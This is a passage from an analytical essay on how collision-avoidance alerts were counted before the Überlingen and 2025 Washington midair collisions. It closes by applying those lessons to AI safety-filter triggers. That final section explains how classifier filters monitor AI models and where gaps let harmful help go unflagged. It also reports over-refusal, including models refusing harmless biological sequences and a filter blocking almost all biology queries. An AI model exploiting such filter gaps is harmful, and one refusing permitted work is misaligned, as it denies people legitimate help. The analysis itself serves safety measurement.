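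TCAS's failure to reverse its RAs contributed to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at FL360 when the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew then received an RA to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed, while the Boeing's crew followed its RA, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. TCAS version 7.0 did not allow a reversal while the aircraft were manoeuvring vertically at the same altitude, so the Boeing's crew never received an RA to climb.

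An Airbus A320 crew misunderstood a TCAS instruction in French airspace in 2003. Their aircraft was climbing at about 3,300 feet a minute towards FL260, below another A320 at FL270. TCAS instructed the crew to reduce their climb rate to 1,000 feet a minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000. The aircraft climbed 1,200 feet above its cleared level, and the two passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 NM apart horizontally.

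EUROCONTROL multiplied the frequency of each type of event by the probability that one would end in a collision:

collision risk = events per flight hour × probability of collision per event

| | Failed reversal | Misunderstood instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Events per million flight hours | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Probability that an event ends in a collision | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 700 |
| Collisions per 100 million flight hours | 2.2 | 0.54 |

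To get the probability of a collision, EUROCONTROL compared the average miss distances with the dimensions of a near midair collision. It then assumed that one near collision in ten would be an actual collision. For the misunderstood instruction, the average miss distances were 570 feet vertically and 1.0 NM (6,076 feet) horizontally:

(100 ÷ 570) × (500 ÷ 6,076) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0014, or about 1 in 700

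Together, the two problems carried a risk of 2.74 collisions per 100 million flight hours. European aircraft flew about 14 million hours a year, so the expected rate was 0.38 collisions a year, or roughly one every three years. The risk was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment, which is one per billion flight hours.

Failed reversals made up 55% of the events but 80% of the collision risk after weighting, because they brought aircraft closer together.

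### How firm is one collision every three years?

EUROCONTROL gave a 95% confidence interval of one collision every two to five years, which seems too narrow. The rate of failed reversals came from just two events in 422,661 flight hours at one airline, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 per million flight hours. That uncertainty alone would widen the range to between one collision every nine years and more than one a year.

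Later data gave a lower estimate of the collision rate. EUROCONTROL examined 1,268 RAs in French and British radar data from 2009, covering about 3.4 million flight hours, and found two failed reversals and two possible cases of misunderstood instructions. Combining these with the earlier events gave an estimate of one collision every 7.5 years. Using only events from 2008 and 2009 gave one every 9.5 years, with a 95% interval of 4 to 28 years.

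EUROCONTROL suggests that crews had become more aware of the problems, and that analysts may have searched for them less aggressively. Nobody had identified the earlier serious cases until analysts looked for this particular failure, so the count depends on the search. The first estimate may also have been too high by chance, as often happens when analysts estimate a problem's rate from the same events that drew attention to it.

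The combined estimate contains a small inconsistency in its rate of failed reversals. The published rate of 1.2 per million flight hours matches all 14 known events, but EUROCONTROL says it does not know the relevant hours for two of them, Überlingen and a Japanese accident. The other 12 give a rate of 1.0 per million hours, which would change the combined estimate to one collision about every eight years.

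The formula is a larger source of doubt. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that another method, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives probabilities a quarter as large. Dividing the size of the near-collision zone by the average miss distance only roughly estimates the share of events inside the zone. If miss distances were spread evenly from zero to twice the average, for example, each of the two fractions should be half as large, and the collision risk would also be a quarter as large.

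| Estimate | Collisions per billion flight hours | The same, divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| All known events | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Recent events only | 7.6 | 1.9 |

All six figures exceed the tolerable rate of one per billion flight hours. The risk falls below that rate, to 0.6, only when the method that gives lower estimates is combined with the most favourable end of the interval for recent events. The evidence therefore supported fixing the two problems more strongly than it supported any particular estimate of the years between collisions.

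Chabert and Arino (2010) presented the calculation in *TCAS Safety Study* at EASA that July and called for the rapid introduction of TCAS version 7.1, which European rules later required.

### Objections to the models

Collisions are too rare to test such predictions properly. Überlingen is the only European collision among the failed reversals that EUROCONTROL lists. If the rate were one collision every three years, the chance of none in the almost eight years between Überlingen and the 2010 report would have been about 7%. At one every 7.5 years, it would have been about 35%. The lack of collisions in that period favours the lower estimate, but not conclusively.

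Modellers say they can compare two versions of TCAS more reliably than they can predict the number of collisions. They run both versions through the same simulated encounters, so many errors in the encounter model affect both equally. Espindle and colleagues estimated that, when one crew ignored its RA, version 7.1 would prevent 187 near collisions per billion flight hours and cause 6.3. That is about 30 prevented for each one caused, though their report's text gives the ratio as 3.7, apparently an arithmetic error. If the model's encounter rate were twice the true rate, correcting it would halve both numbers and leave the ratio unchanged.

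The same approach partly addresses the objection that simulated pilots comply more reliably than real ones. The standard simulation assumes that pilots respond in the ideal way the designers of TCAS expected. Espindle and colleagues also varied the share of pilots who respond, from none to all, and found that throughout that range, keeping version 7.0 was riskier than upgrading. This finding therefore holds whatever the real share is, although the fivefold estimate depends on that share.

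Encounter models also go out of date. Before the Lincoln Laboratory model, the latest one based on American data came from the early 1990s. Between the two models, airlines bought many regional jets, traffic became denser, and controllers began to use smaller vertical separation at high altitude. Older models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter. The difference between the American and European results shows that a risk ratio from one airspace may be wrong by a factor of two in another.

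Modellers can check a model against recorded RAs. Espindle and colleagues did this with 10,702 aircraft tracks from busy American terminal areas. Below FL180, 60% to 70% of the aircraft were flying level, similar to the share in the model. The check covered only terminal areas and one feature of the encounters. A model of 2008 traffic would also need a new check today.

The encounter model also contained only two aircraft at a time, so it left out the risk that a crew that levels off to avoid one aircraft could conflict with a third. The team recreated some real encounters over Boston with other traffic nearby, and found that the new "level off" instruction caused no additional RAs with third aircraft. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the team could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded encounters.

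Safety layers can fail together, which is the hardest problem for both models and event scores. Suppose controllers act too late in one conflict in 100, and crews ignore one RA in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in one conflict in 1,000. But if a late instruction leads the crew to ignore the RA half the time, both happen in one conflict in 200, five times as often.

Überlingen followed this pattern. The controller was trying to restore separation when he gave his late instruction, and the Tupolev's crew followed it against the RA. A failed transponder can link the layers even more directly, by weakening several at once. EUROCONTROL warns that it can defeat every barrier except the pilots seeing the other aircraft. An assessor who credits TCAS as a remaining barrier in such an event would make the event look safer than it was.

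Modellers can include some of these links by simulating controllers, STCA and TCAS together, as Aveneau and colleagues did, but they have to know which links to include. Barrier reviews can help identify them, because investigators follow a real event through every layer and can see when one failure led to the next. But reviewers usually see only events that somebody reported or software detected, so they can miss a link that has not yet caused a serious incident.

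## The Washington midair collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB completed its investigation a year later, having gathered activation counts, radar encounters and written reports for this one airport. Its findings show what each kind of evidence contained before the collision, which no safety net prevented.

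Airliners near the airport received fewer RAs per flight than the national average. Over much of the same period, radar recorded airliners and helicopters within 1 NM and 400 feet of each other about 13 times a day.

### The collision

The jet, operated by PSA Airlines as American Airlines flight 5342, was approaching runway 1 from the south with 64 people on board. The tower controller wanted more space between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. He asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead, and they agreed. A Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the river on Route 4, a charted helicopter route with a 200-foot altitude limit beside the airport.

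Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would be about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. The route did not keep the aircraft apart, so controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft usually takes responsibility for staying clear of it.

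About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 NM away. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet, which was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. Because of poor radio reception, the crew also did not hear the word "circling" in the controller's message, so they did not learn that the jet was changing runways.

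The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were available to split the work. He had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision, according to NTSB chairwoman Homendy in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

Two safety nets activated. The tower's conflict alert, the American counterpart of STCA, began 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later the jet's TCAS issued a TA, when the aircraft were about 1 NM apart. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, which blocked most of it. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact, and the aircraft collided at about 278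 feet.

The jet received no RA because TCAS withholds RAs below 900 feet in a descent, and the jet was at 448 feet when the TA sounded. The designers set this limit when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger RAs in arriving aircraft. Transponders can now report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has lowered the limit. The collision is therefore a missed alert if only RAs count as alerts.

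The conflict alert sounded before the collision, but controllers at the airport heard it often. It was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the preceding half hour. The NTSB cites estimates that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts and warns that controllers can become desensitised to them. The controller responded to this one within about six seconds, but the alert looked and sounded the same for a mild conflict as for an imminent collision.

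### What the counts recorded

Much of the evidence came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme that pools airlines' flight data, safety reports and radar data. The FAA also used PDARS, a radar analysis system it normally uses to study how efficiently traffic flows. The RAs received on the ground came from ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their position and other data.

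| What analysts counted | Period | Area | Other aircraft | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAs in airline flight data | 2021–2024 | Near the airport | Helicopters | 5,328 | 111 |
| RAs in airline flight data | 2021–2024 | Near the airport | Helicopters | 78 | 1.6 |
| RAs received on the ground | April 2023–March 2025 | Within 10 NM | Any | 366 | 15.3 |
| Encounters within 1 NM and 400 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | Near the airport | Helicopters | 15,214 | 390 |
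| Encounters within 600 ft and 400 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | Near the airport | Helicopters | 210 | 5.4 |
| Encounters within 1,500 ft and 200 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | Near the airport | Helicopters | 85 | 2.2 |
| Encounters within 1,000 ft (PDARS) | January 2018–February 2025 | Helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Helicopters | 4,067 | 65.6 |
| Encounters within 500 ft (PDARS) | January 2018–February 2025 | Helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Helicopters | 348 | 5.6 |
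| Encounters that ARIA selected for review | June 2022–May 2025 | Around the airport | Any | 874 | 24.3 |

The PDARS averages do not match the stated period. Dividing the totals by the averages gives 62 months, but the period lasts 86 months, so two years of data may be missing. If the totals cover all 86 months, the averages should be about 47 and 4 encounters a month.

Written reports of close calls were much rarer. The totals below are for events near the airport and cover only encounters between airplanes and helicopters, except for the total from the FAA's near-midair database, which covers any aircraft.

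| Source | Period | Reports | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntary | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers, mandatory | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers, voluntary | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| FAA near-midair database | January 1987–March 2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
| US Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

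Adding these reports would count some events twice, because a pilot and a controller may both report the same close call. Price (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that even the first and later estimates of radar encounters conflicted. She led the NTSB group formed to sort out the data.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The largest number, 15,214, mostly measures how much the airport relied on visual separation. The normal radar minimum there between an airliner and a helicopter flying visually was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. All these encounters were inside both limits, so in each one either somebody was applying visual separation or the aircraft had lost separation, and the radar data do not show which.

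A record of approved visual separation also would not show that a pilot was watching the other aircraft. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight 15 to 20 seconds before he saw it, because otherwise the controller might have made him hold. He believed the traffic was no threat in those cases. If other pilots did the same, visual separation provided less protection than thousands of uneventful encounters would suggest.

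RAs were much rarer than encounters because TCAS could not issue them in the airspace closest to the runways. An airliner on a normal 3-degree approach descends about 318 feet per NM, so it passes 900 feet about 2.8 NM before touchdown and cannot receive an RA after that.

A helicopter at Route 4's 200-foot limit would be 700 feet below an airliner at 900 feet. TCAS normally issues an RA only if the vertical gap is 600 feet or less, or will close within 15 seconds. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute would need 60 seconds to reach the helicopter's altitude, so neither condition is met. By the time the gap has shrunk to 600 feet, the airliner is at 800 feet, where TCAS no longer issues RAs. A helicopter that obeyed the limit would therefore almost never cause an RA in an airliner on a normal approach, however close the two later came.

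In more than half of the 78 helicopter-related RAs, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude. ASIAS had found clusters of RAs near the Wilson Bridge, about 3.5 NM south of the airport, and near Georgetown and the Memorial Bridge to the north, but no similar cluster closer to the airport. If every helicopter crew had kept to the altitude limits, there would probably have been fewer RAs, but Route 4's design would still have left 75 feet or less between some aircraft.

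TAs continue at lower altitudes, which helps explain why flight data contained 68 of them for every helicopter-related RA. The true ratio was probably higher, because nearly all flights in ASIAS record RAs but only about 42% record TAs. If the other flights had TAs at the same rate, the monthly figure would be about 264 instead of 111. The NTSB also says about half of the airliners using this airport did not record TAs, which would put the figure nearer 220.

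Like the RA data, pilots' reports can miss conflicts below 900 feet. PSA required its crews to report RAs but not TAs, so they had no duty to report a conflict below that height. They could report one voluntarily, but a pilot who was keeping the other aircraft in sight would have had little reason to.

The reports were few, but they came closest to describing the accident before it happened. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airliner and then appeared to turn into its path. Another described changing course at about 400 feet to avoid a helicopter. Controllers wrote that it was difficult to handle helicopters and airliners at the same time. A count of close calls would have recorded each of these accounts as one event and left out the details.

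### An ordinary RA rate

From February 2020 to February 2025, aircraft near the airport had 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. An analyst using RA rates to decide where to look for midair collision risk would have had little reason to start in Washington.

If the ranking runs from the highest rate to the lowest, the airport was slightly above the middle of the list despite its below-average rate. That would happen if a few airports with very high rates raised the average. Many of the RAs at those airports may have been routine, like the ones Olszta and Olson found against visual traffic 500 feet away.

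The rate also depends on the area it covers. ASIAS counted 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 24,200 a month. At that traffic level, the 15.3 ground-received RAs a month would be about 6.3 per 10,000 operations. The rate of 13.9 may cover a wider area than 10 NM, and the two figures come from different periods and recording systems. These differences do not invalidate the ranking if analysts treated every airport alike, but they make 13.9 a poor estimate of how often crews had RAs close to the runways.

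The rate combines conflicts with every type of intruder, so a fall in conflicts between airliners could hide a rise in conflicts with helicopters. Even a separate rate for helicopters would have included hardly any conflicts between landing airliners and helicopters at the correct height on Route 4.

In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the jet's crew a TA eight seconds earlier than TCAS did but still no RA. When the NTSB simulated ACAS Xa with RAs allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA study lower altitude limits. If the FAA adopts them, RA counts near airports will probably rise for that reason alone.

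### Unidentified intruders and false RAs

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to identify the intruder in each of the 366 RAs received on the ground. It found a confident match for 123, a doubtful match for 115 and no match for 128. Of the 123 confident matches, 56 involved helicopters. Police forces and medical services owned nearly all of those helicopters.

This does not establish that military helicopters caused few conflicts. Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes within 5 NM of the airport from January 2024 to January 2025. Their crews may have stayed low enough to avoid causing RAs. Military helicopters may also have been harder to identify, because they do not always broadcast their position through ADS-B. The accident helicopter did not, because its transponder had been installed with the wrong settings.

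The 56 RAs involving identified helicopters alone amount to 2.3 a month, more than the 1.6 a month in airline flight data. If helicopters caused the same share of the other 243 RAs, the total would be about 167, or seven a month. The flight data cover only airlines that contribute to ASIAS, while ground receivers can also pick up RAs from other operators, so the two counts should differ somewhat.

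In March 2025, the last month of this two-year period, crews near the airport reported RAs against aircraft that did not exist. The NTSB does not mention these false RAs in its account of the RA data or say whether analysts removed them. Some could be among the 128 RAs with no matching aircraft, although an RA against a real aircraft would also have no match if that aircraft was missing from the radar database.

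A few false RAs would barely affect the two-year average. Even 15, about a normal month's total, would be only 4% of the 366. But if all 15 fell in March 2025, they could double that month's figure, and an analyst comparing the months before and after the accident might mistake them for a sharp rise in conflicts. Publishing the dates of the unmatched RAs would show whether they cluster around the reported events.

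### Who held which data

No organisation was routinely combining the evidence to measure the risk between airliners and helicopters.

| Organisation | Evidence it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| PSA Airlines | Its pilots' reports, RAs from its own flights and pooled airline data | The FAA's counts of radar encounters |
| US Army | Its own hazard and near-miss reports | Flight data monitoring and access to ASIAS |
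| ASIAS | Pilots' and controllers' reports, pooled flight data and radar encounters | Active monitoring of radar encounters and ground-received RAs |
| FAA air traffic organisation | Radar encounters, controllers' reports and some airline data | A standard measure of close encounters |

PSA Airlines studied the resolution advisories (RAs) its crews received, but it relied on others to identify the helicopters involved. Pooled data reached the airline three to six months late. It had found problems with taxiing aircraft at the airport but no heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

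The Army had even less data. Its near-miss system contained 24 events, none of them near Washington. Pilots in the brigade responsible for these flights had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the accident. An Army official testified that defence policy required a flight data programme but that nobody had funded it.

Such a programme would probably have found one problem even without any alerts. The FAA's later radar analysis identified 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025, and on 260 of them the helicopter exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Many Army pilots wrongly believed that staying below the limit kept them clear of airliners, and altimeter errors could put them above it without their knowledge. Counting flights above the limit would have shown that the supposed margin was unreliable, although enforcing the limit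 would not have made the route safe.

Other helicopter operators often did not know that they had caused RAs. The crew of a helicopter without TCAS receives no RA when an airliner's TCAS issues one against it. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its involvement, which suggests that simply telling operators can help.

Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB could request ASIAS information only about specific US airline accidents, and the programme's board had to approve each request. The NTSB could use these data to investigate the collision but not to monitor the airport for signs that one might happen.

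### Why the warnings did not change the route

Missing data are only part of the explanation, because controllers had already identified the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the tower formed a helicopter working group. Its members proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They later asked the FAA to mark places with a higher collision risk, including the site of the 2025 collision, as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart.

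The FAA did neither. It rejected the hotspots because its charting rules reserved the term for ground movements. Members of the group recalled that senior managers did not explain the decision on Route 4 to them. FAA rules also required an annual review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

It is unclear whether better counts would have changed these decisions. A count of several hundred close encounters a month might have persuaded managers who could dismiss a few controllers' concerns as local opinion. But the managers already knew of a near collision, a specific location and a simple remedy. The NTSB's probable cause includes failures both to review data and to act on recommendations.

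FAA staff also reviewed encounters in a way that made the pattern easy to miss. ARIA, which ranks encounters by risk, sent 874 for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. According to the NTSB, the reviewers concentrated on whether people had followed the rules. Visual separation was within the rules, so reviewers could find nothing to correct even in a dangerous encounter.

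The FAA had started a process called barrier analysis review, which might have worked better. Analysts look at individual encounters and at the combined data to find where risk is building up and why. They could have asked what would prevent an airliner and a helicopter from colliding below 900 feet if the helicopter crew was watching the wrong aircraft. In that situation, only a late instruction from the controller, the airliner crew seeing the helicopter, or chance could have prevented a collision.

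The FAA introduced these reviews in 2022 but stopped them after three months to revise the procedure. By January 2026 it was trying the revised version in limited areas and had no timetable for national use. A completed programme might not have selected this route, but it would have given analysts a reason to study repeated encounters in which nobody had broken a rule.

Some staff also had reason to keep quiet. An air traffic safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before speaking to investigators. She described mandatory reports that nobody filed and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. But controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system. Both accounts may be true, since local managers may not react the same way to a confidential report as to an open one.

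### Two recommendations about the data

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the recommendations that followed, two of which directly concern the counts.

Under Recommendation A-26-37, the FAA would write an objective definition of a close proximity encounter and create a public database of such encounters and their locations. The definition matters because the count depends on the distances chosen. For Washington between October 2021 and December 2024, it was 85, 210 or 15,214. A common definition would let analysts compare airports and follow each one over time.

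The database would also fill a public information gap left in 2021, when the FAA stopped adding to its public near-midair database because of a software change. Radar counts would not depend on whether a crew noticed an encounter or whether TCAS could issue an RA. They would still include many well-managed encounters, so the database would be more useful if it also recorded closing speed and whether visual separation was in use.

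Under Recommendation A-26-38, the FAA would notify everyone involved soon after a near midair collision or an RA, while the data are still available. The laboratory's experience supports this, because working after the accident it could confidently identify only a third of the intruders. A prompt search would probably identify more, and each operator could ask its crew what they had seen and intended.

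By September 2026, the NTSB had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 new recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One dispute concerned ADS-B In, equipment that lets crews receive other aircraft's broadcasts. It is unclear whether the two data recommendations were among the 11.

Congress had not settled the matter by July 2026 either. The House and Senate had each passed a safety bill but were still negotiating over the differences (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

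The FAA removed the part of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts in March 2025. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*. Controllers there must now use radar or vertical separation.

This also changes what a count of encounters would mean. Encounters within 1 NM and 400 feet used to be routine in Washington, but if controllers must now keep the aircraft at least 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, each one is a loss of separation. The monthly count should drop from hundreds to nearly zero, and if it didn't, the new rule would not be working. The same UA.News article describes a November 2026 National Academies review, which found that some of the weaknesses in the safety system persisted.

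### How much of this is hindsight?

Investigators chose what to count after they knew where the collision had happened. They had many databases and many possible distances to choose from, so they were likely to find some alarming number. A fair test would have to show that the same measure would have flagged Washington before the collision without also flagging most other airports.

The RA rate fails this test. Any threshold low enough to include Washington would have required the FAA to investigate at least 114 of 257 airports, or 44%, again assuming that the ranking starts with the highest rate.

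The NTSB gives no comparable figures on radar encounters at other airports, so nobody can yet say how many of them would have stood out. After the accident, the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other airports using PDARS, TCAS events and reports of near collisions. It found hazards and proposed action on the most important ones, so Washington was probably not the only airport with a problem. But the FAA did not include Washington in this analysis, and the NTSB does not say how many airports the FAA flagged.

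The FAA could answer the question by applying the same distances to every airport's radar data for 2021 to 2024. If Washington ranked near the top, its count would have been a useful warning. If 50 airports had similar counts, the count would have been a reasonable way to choose airports for closer study but weak evidence that a collision was likely at any one of them.

Percentages could have made the danger look smaller than it was. The 85 encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically were about 0.009% of commercial takeoffs and landings, but most of those flights could not have met a helicopter in the way flight 5342 did. Only about 7% of aircraft landing towards the north used runway 33. To measure the risk on that approach, an analyst would need to divide its close encounters by landings on runway 33, preferably only those with a helicopter nearby.

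A rough calculation suggests that the 85 encounters deserved attention even without a comparison. If they were spread evenly within those distances, a third would have been within 500 feet horizontally and half within 100 feet vertically. With EUROCONTROL's assumption that one near collision in ten is an actual collision, the estimate is:

85 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 ≈ 1.4 collisions in 39 months

That is one collision about every 2.3 years. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because pilots who can see each other keep apart deliberately, so their distances are not random. But even if it were ten times too high, the true rate would be about one collision every 23 years at a single airport. An analyst could have made this calculation before January 2025 and used it to justify a closer look at the route.

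The strongest evidence against the route was available before the collision and did not depend on any count. The controllers' working group had asked for changes years earlier, and FAA audits of the tower had raised concerns about conflicts between helicopters and airliners. Anyone with the helicopter chart and the descent angle for runway 33 could also have calculated that the two paths were about 75 feet apart.

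## What this implies for counting AI filter triggers

Developers of AI chatbots and coding assistants also rely on last-line alerts. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, checks each conversation and blocks it if it seems to involve something prohibited, such as help with a biological weapon. A filter trigger occurs each time the classifier flags or blocks something. As with RAs, not every trigger means that an earlier safeguard failed.

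Most published comparisons between aviation and AI concern incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does, but it treats such analogies as partial. A pilot writing for CircleID finds the comparison with NASA's confidential reporting system partly sound. This section's closer comparison, between filter triggers and resolution advisories (RAs), is an inference from how the two kinds of system work.

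### The layers around a model

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is a well-documented example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. On most interfaces, a less capable model then answers any blocked request.

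Other safeguards come before the filter. Anthropic lists access controls and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse and gives approved security researchers wider access. It may revoke a user's access when suspicious activity on the account passes a set threshold. Developers can also screen prompts before the model answers.

A demand on the filter therefore occurs when these layers have failed and the model produces prohibited content, whether or not the filter catches it. But the layers do not always act in that order. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking as the model writes its answer. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model has no chance to refuse, so the trigger doesn't show that the model would have given a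 harmful answer, just as an RA before any loss of separation doesn't show that separation would have been lost.

### What developers have published

The most useful figures come from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a filter normally scores traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper does not give the number of queries, but for 10 million queries these rates would mean about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 queries marked for refusal.

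The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 filter, which suggests that refusals fell by a factor of almost eight. However, its comparison table gives 0.073% for the previous generation of filter, which would make the fall only about a third. Different thresholds or traffic could explain why the two earlier figures differ. The table also gives lower rates, 0.036% and 0.038%, for two intermediate designs that were easier to defeat than the final one, so a lower trigger rate is not evidence of a better filter.

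The 0.38% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the news site NeuronFeed, it was an increase in the refusal rate measured on 5,000 conversations, which amounts to a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant, so the filter may have added few refusals or none.

More recent figures are mostly relative. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in testing, an August update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85%. Kelly, writing for a software vendor, quotes Anthropic as expecting the cybersecurity filter to intervene about 60% less often in each session of its coding tool, Claude Code, with Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, gives no number but says the company expects its measures to affect "a very small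 portion of traffic".

| Source | Published result | Denominator | Size of denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFeed, on the 2025 filter | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Conversations | 5,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% refused, 5.5% escalated | Queries in one month | Not given |
| Anthropic, on biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Anthropic's tests | Not given |
| Kelly, quoting Anthropic | About 60% fewer interventions | Claude Code sessions | Not given |
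| OpenAI | "Very small portion" | Traffic | Not given |

Readers need the starting rate as well as the relative fall to work out how often the filter triggers. For example, a fall from 10% to 1.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.015% are both 85% reductions.

None of these figures shows how often the model had produced prohibited content when the filter triggered. Most triggers can be false positives even when the refusal rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10 million queries seek prohibited help, and a filter blocks all 100 along with 4,900 harmless queries. It blocks fewer than one in 2,000 harmless queries, but 98% of its triggers are false positives. Developers may call either figure a false-positive rate, so they should publish both and state which is which.

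### Defining a trigger

A single request can be escalated by the probe, blocked by the second stage, answered by another model and retried by the user. A developer could count this as one event or several. Counting each conversation once and recording the later triggers as details would be the closest equivalent to counting encounters in aviation.

How analysts treat refusals can matter even more. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well language models screen biological sequences for hazards, and some models often refused to engage at all. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. If analysts exclude these refusals, they judge each model only on the sequences it assessed. If they count each refusal as a detected hazard, the share of toxins detected changes by a factor of about ten. Refusals correlate with hazard, but a refusal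 does not show that the model recognised one.

### Sorting triggers by cause

The four cases that separate activations from demands in aviation have fairly close equivalents in AI.

| Aviation | AI system | Demand on the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| An RA prevents a collision | The filter stops prohibited content that the model has begun to produce | Yes |
| An RA sounds during a normal level-off | The filter blocks a permitted biology question | No |
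| Faulty data cause an RA | The filter blocks a harmless input because of its format | No |
| Aircraft come too close below the inhibit altitude | The model gives harmful help on a topic that the filter does not cover | Yes, but nothing triggers |

Just as TCAS lacks data on where an aircraft will level off, a filter often lacks information about who is asking a question and why. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign so that its filter misses fewer harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these requests as a "safety margin". When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the filter blocked almost all biology queries, so a count of biology triggers from those weeks would mainly have measured how many people asked about biology.

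*BioFirewall* contains an example closer to a false alert. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only one sequence, which was harmless, and its stated reason was that the sequence contained invalid codes. Analysts who counted this as a wrongly detected hazard would mistakenly look for the fault in how the model detects hazards.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a nuisance. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use requests could help both attackers and defenders. Suppose 100 triggers split 10, 30, 40 and 20 across these categories. The nuisance rate is 90% if only prohibited use justifies a block, 60% if high-risk dual use does too, and 20% if all dual use does. Many of the high-risk dual-use requests may come from professionals doing legitimate work, so a block can follow the developer's policy and still prevent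 no harm.

The case in the fourth row of the table is the most dangerous. Anthropic's list of topics outside the cybersecurity filter includes fraud without malware, cheating in games and financial crime. Other classifiers cover some of these topics, and Anthropic does not consider every topic on the list harmful. But if the model helped a fraudster and no other classifier covered the request, the trigger count would stay the same, as the RA count did when aircraft came too close below 900 feet in Washington. Developers should publish the list of topics the filter does not cover alongside the count, and look for harmful answers on those topics separately.

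### Choosing the exposure

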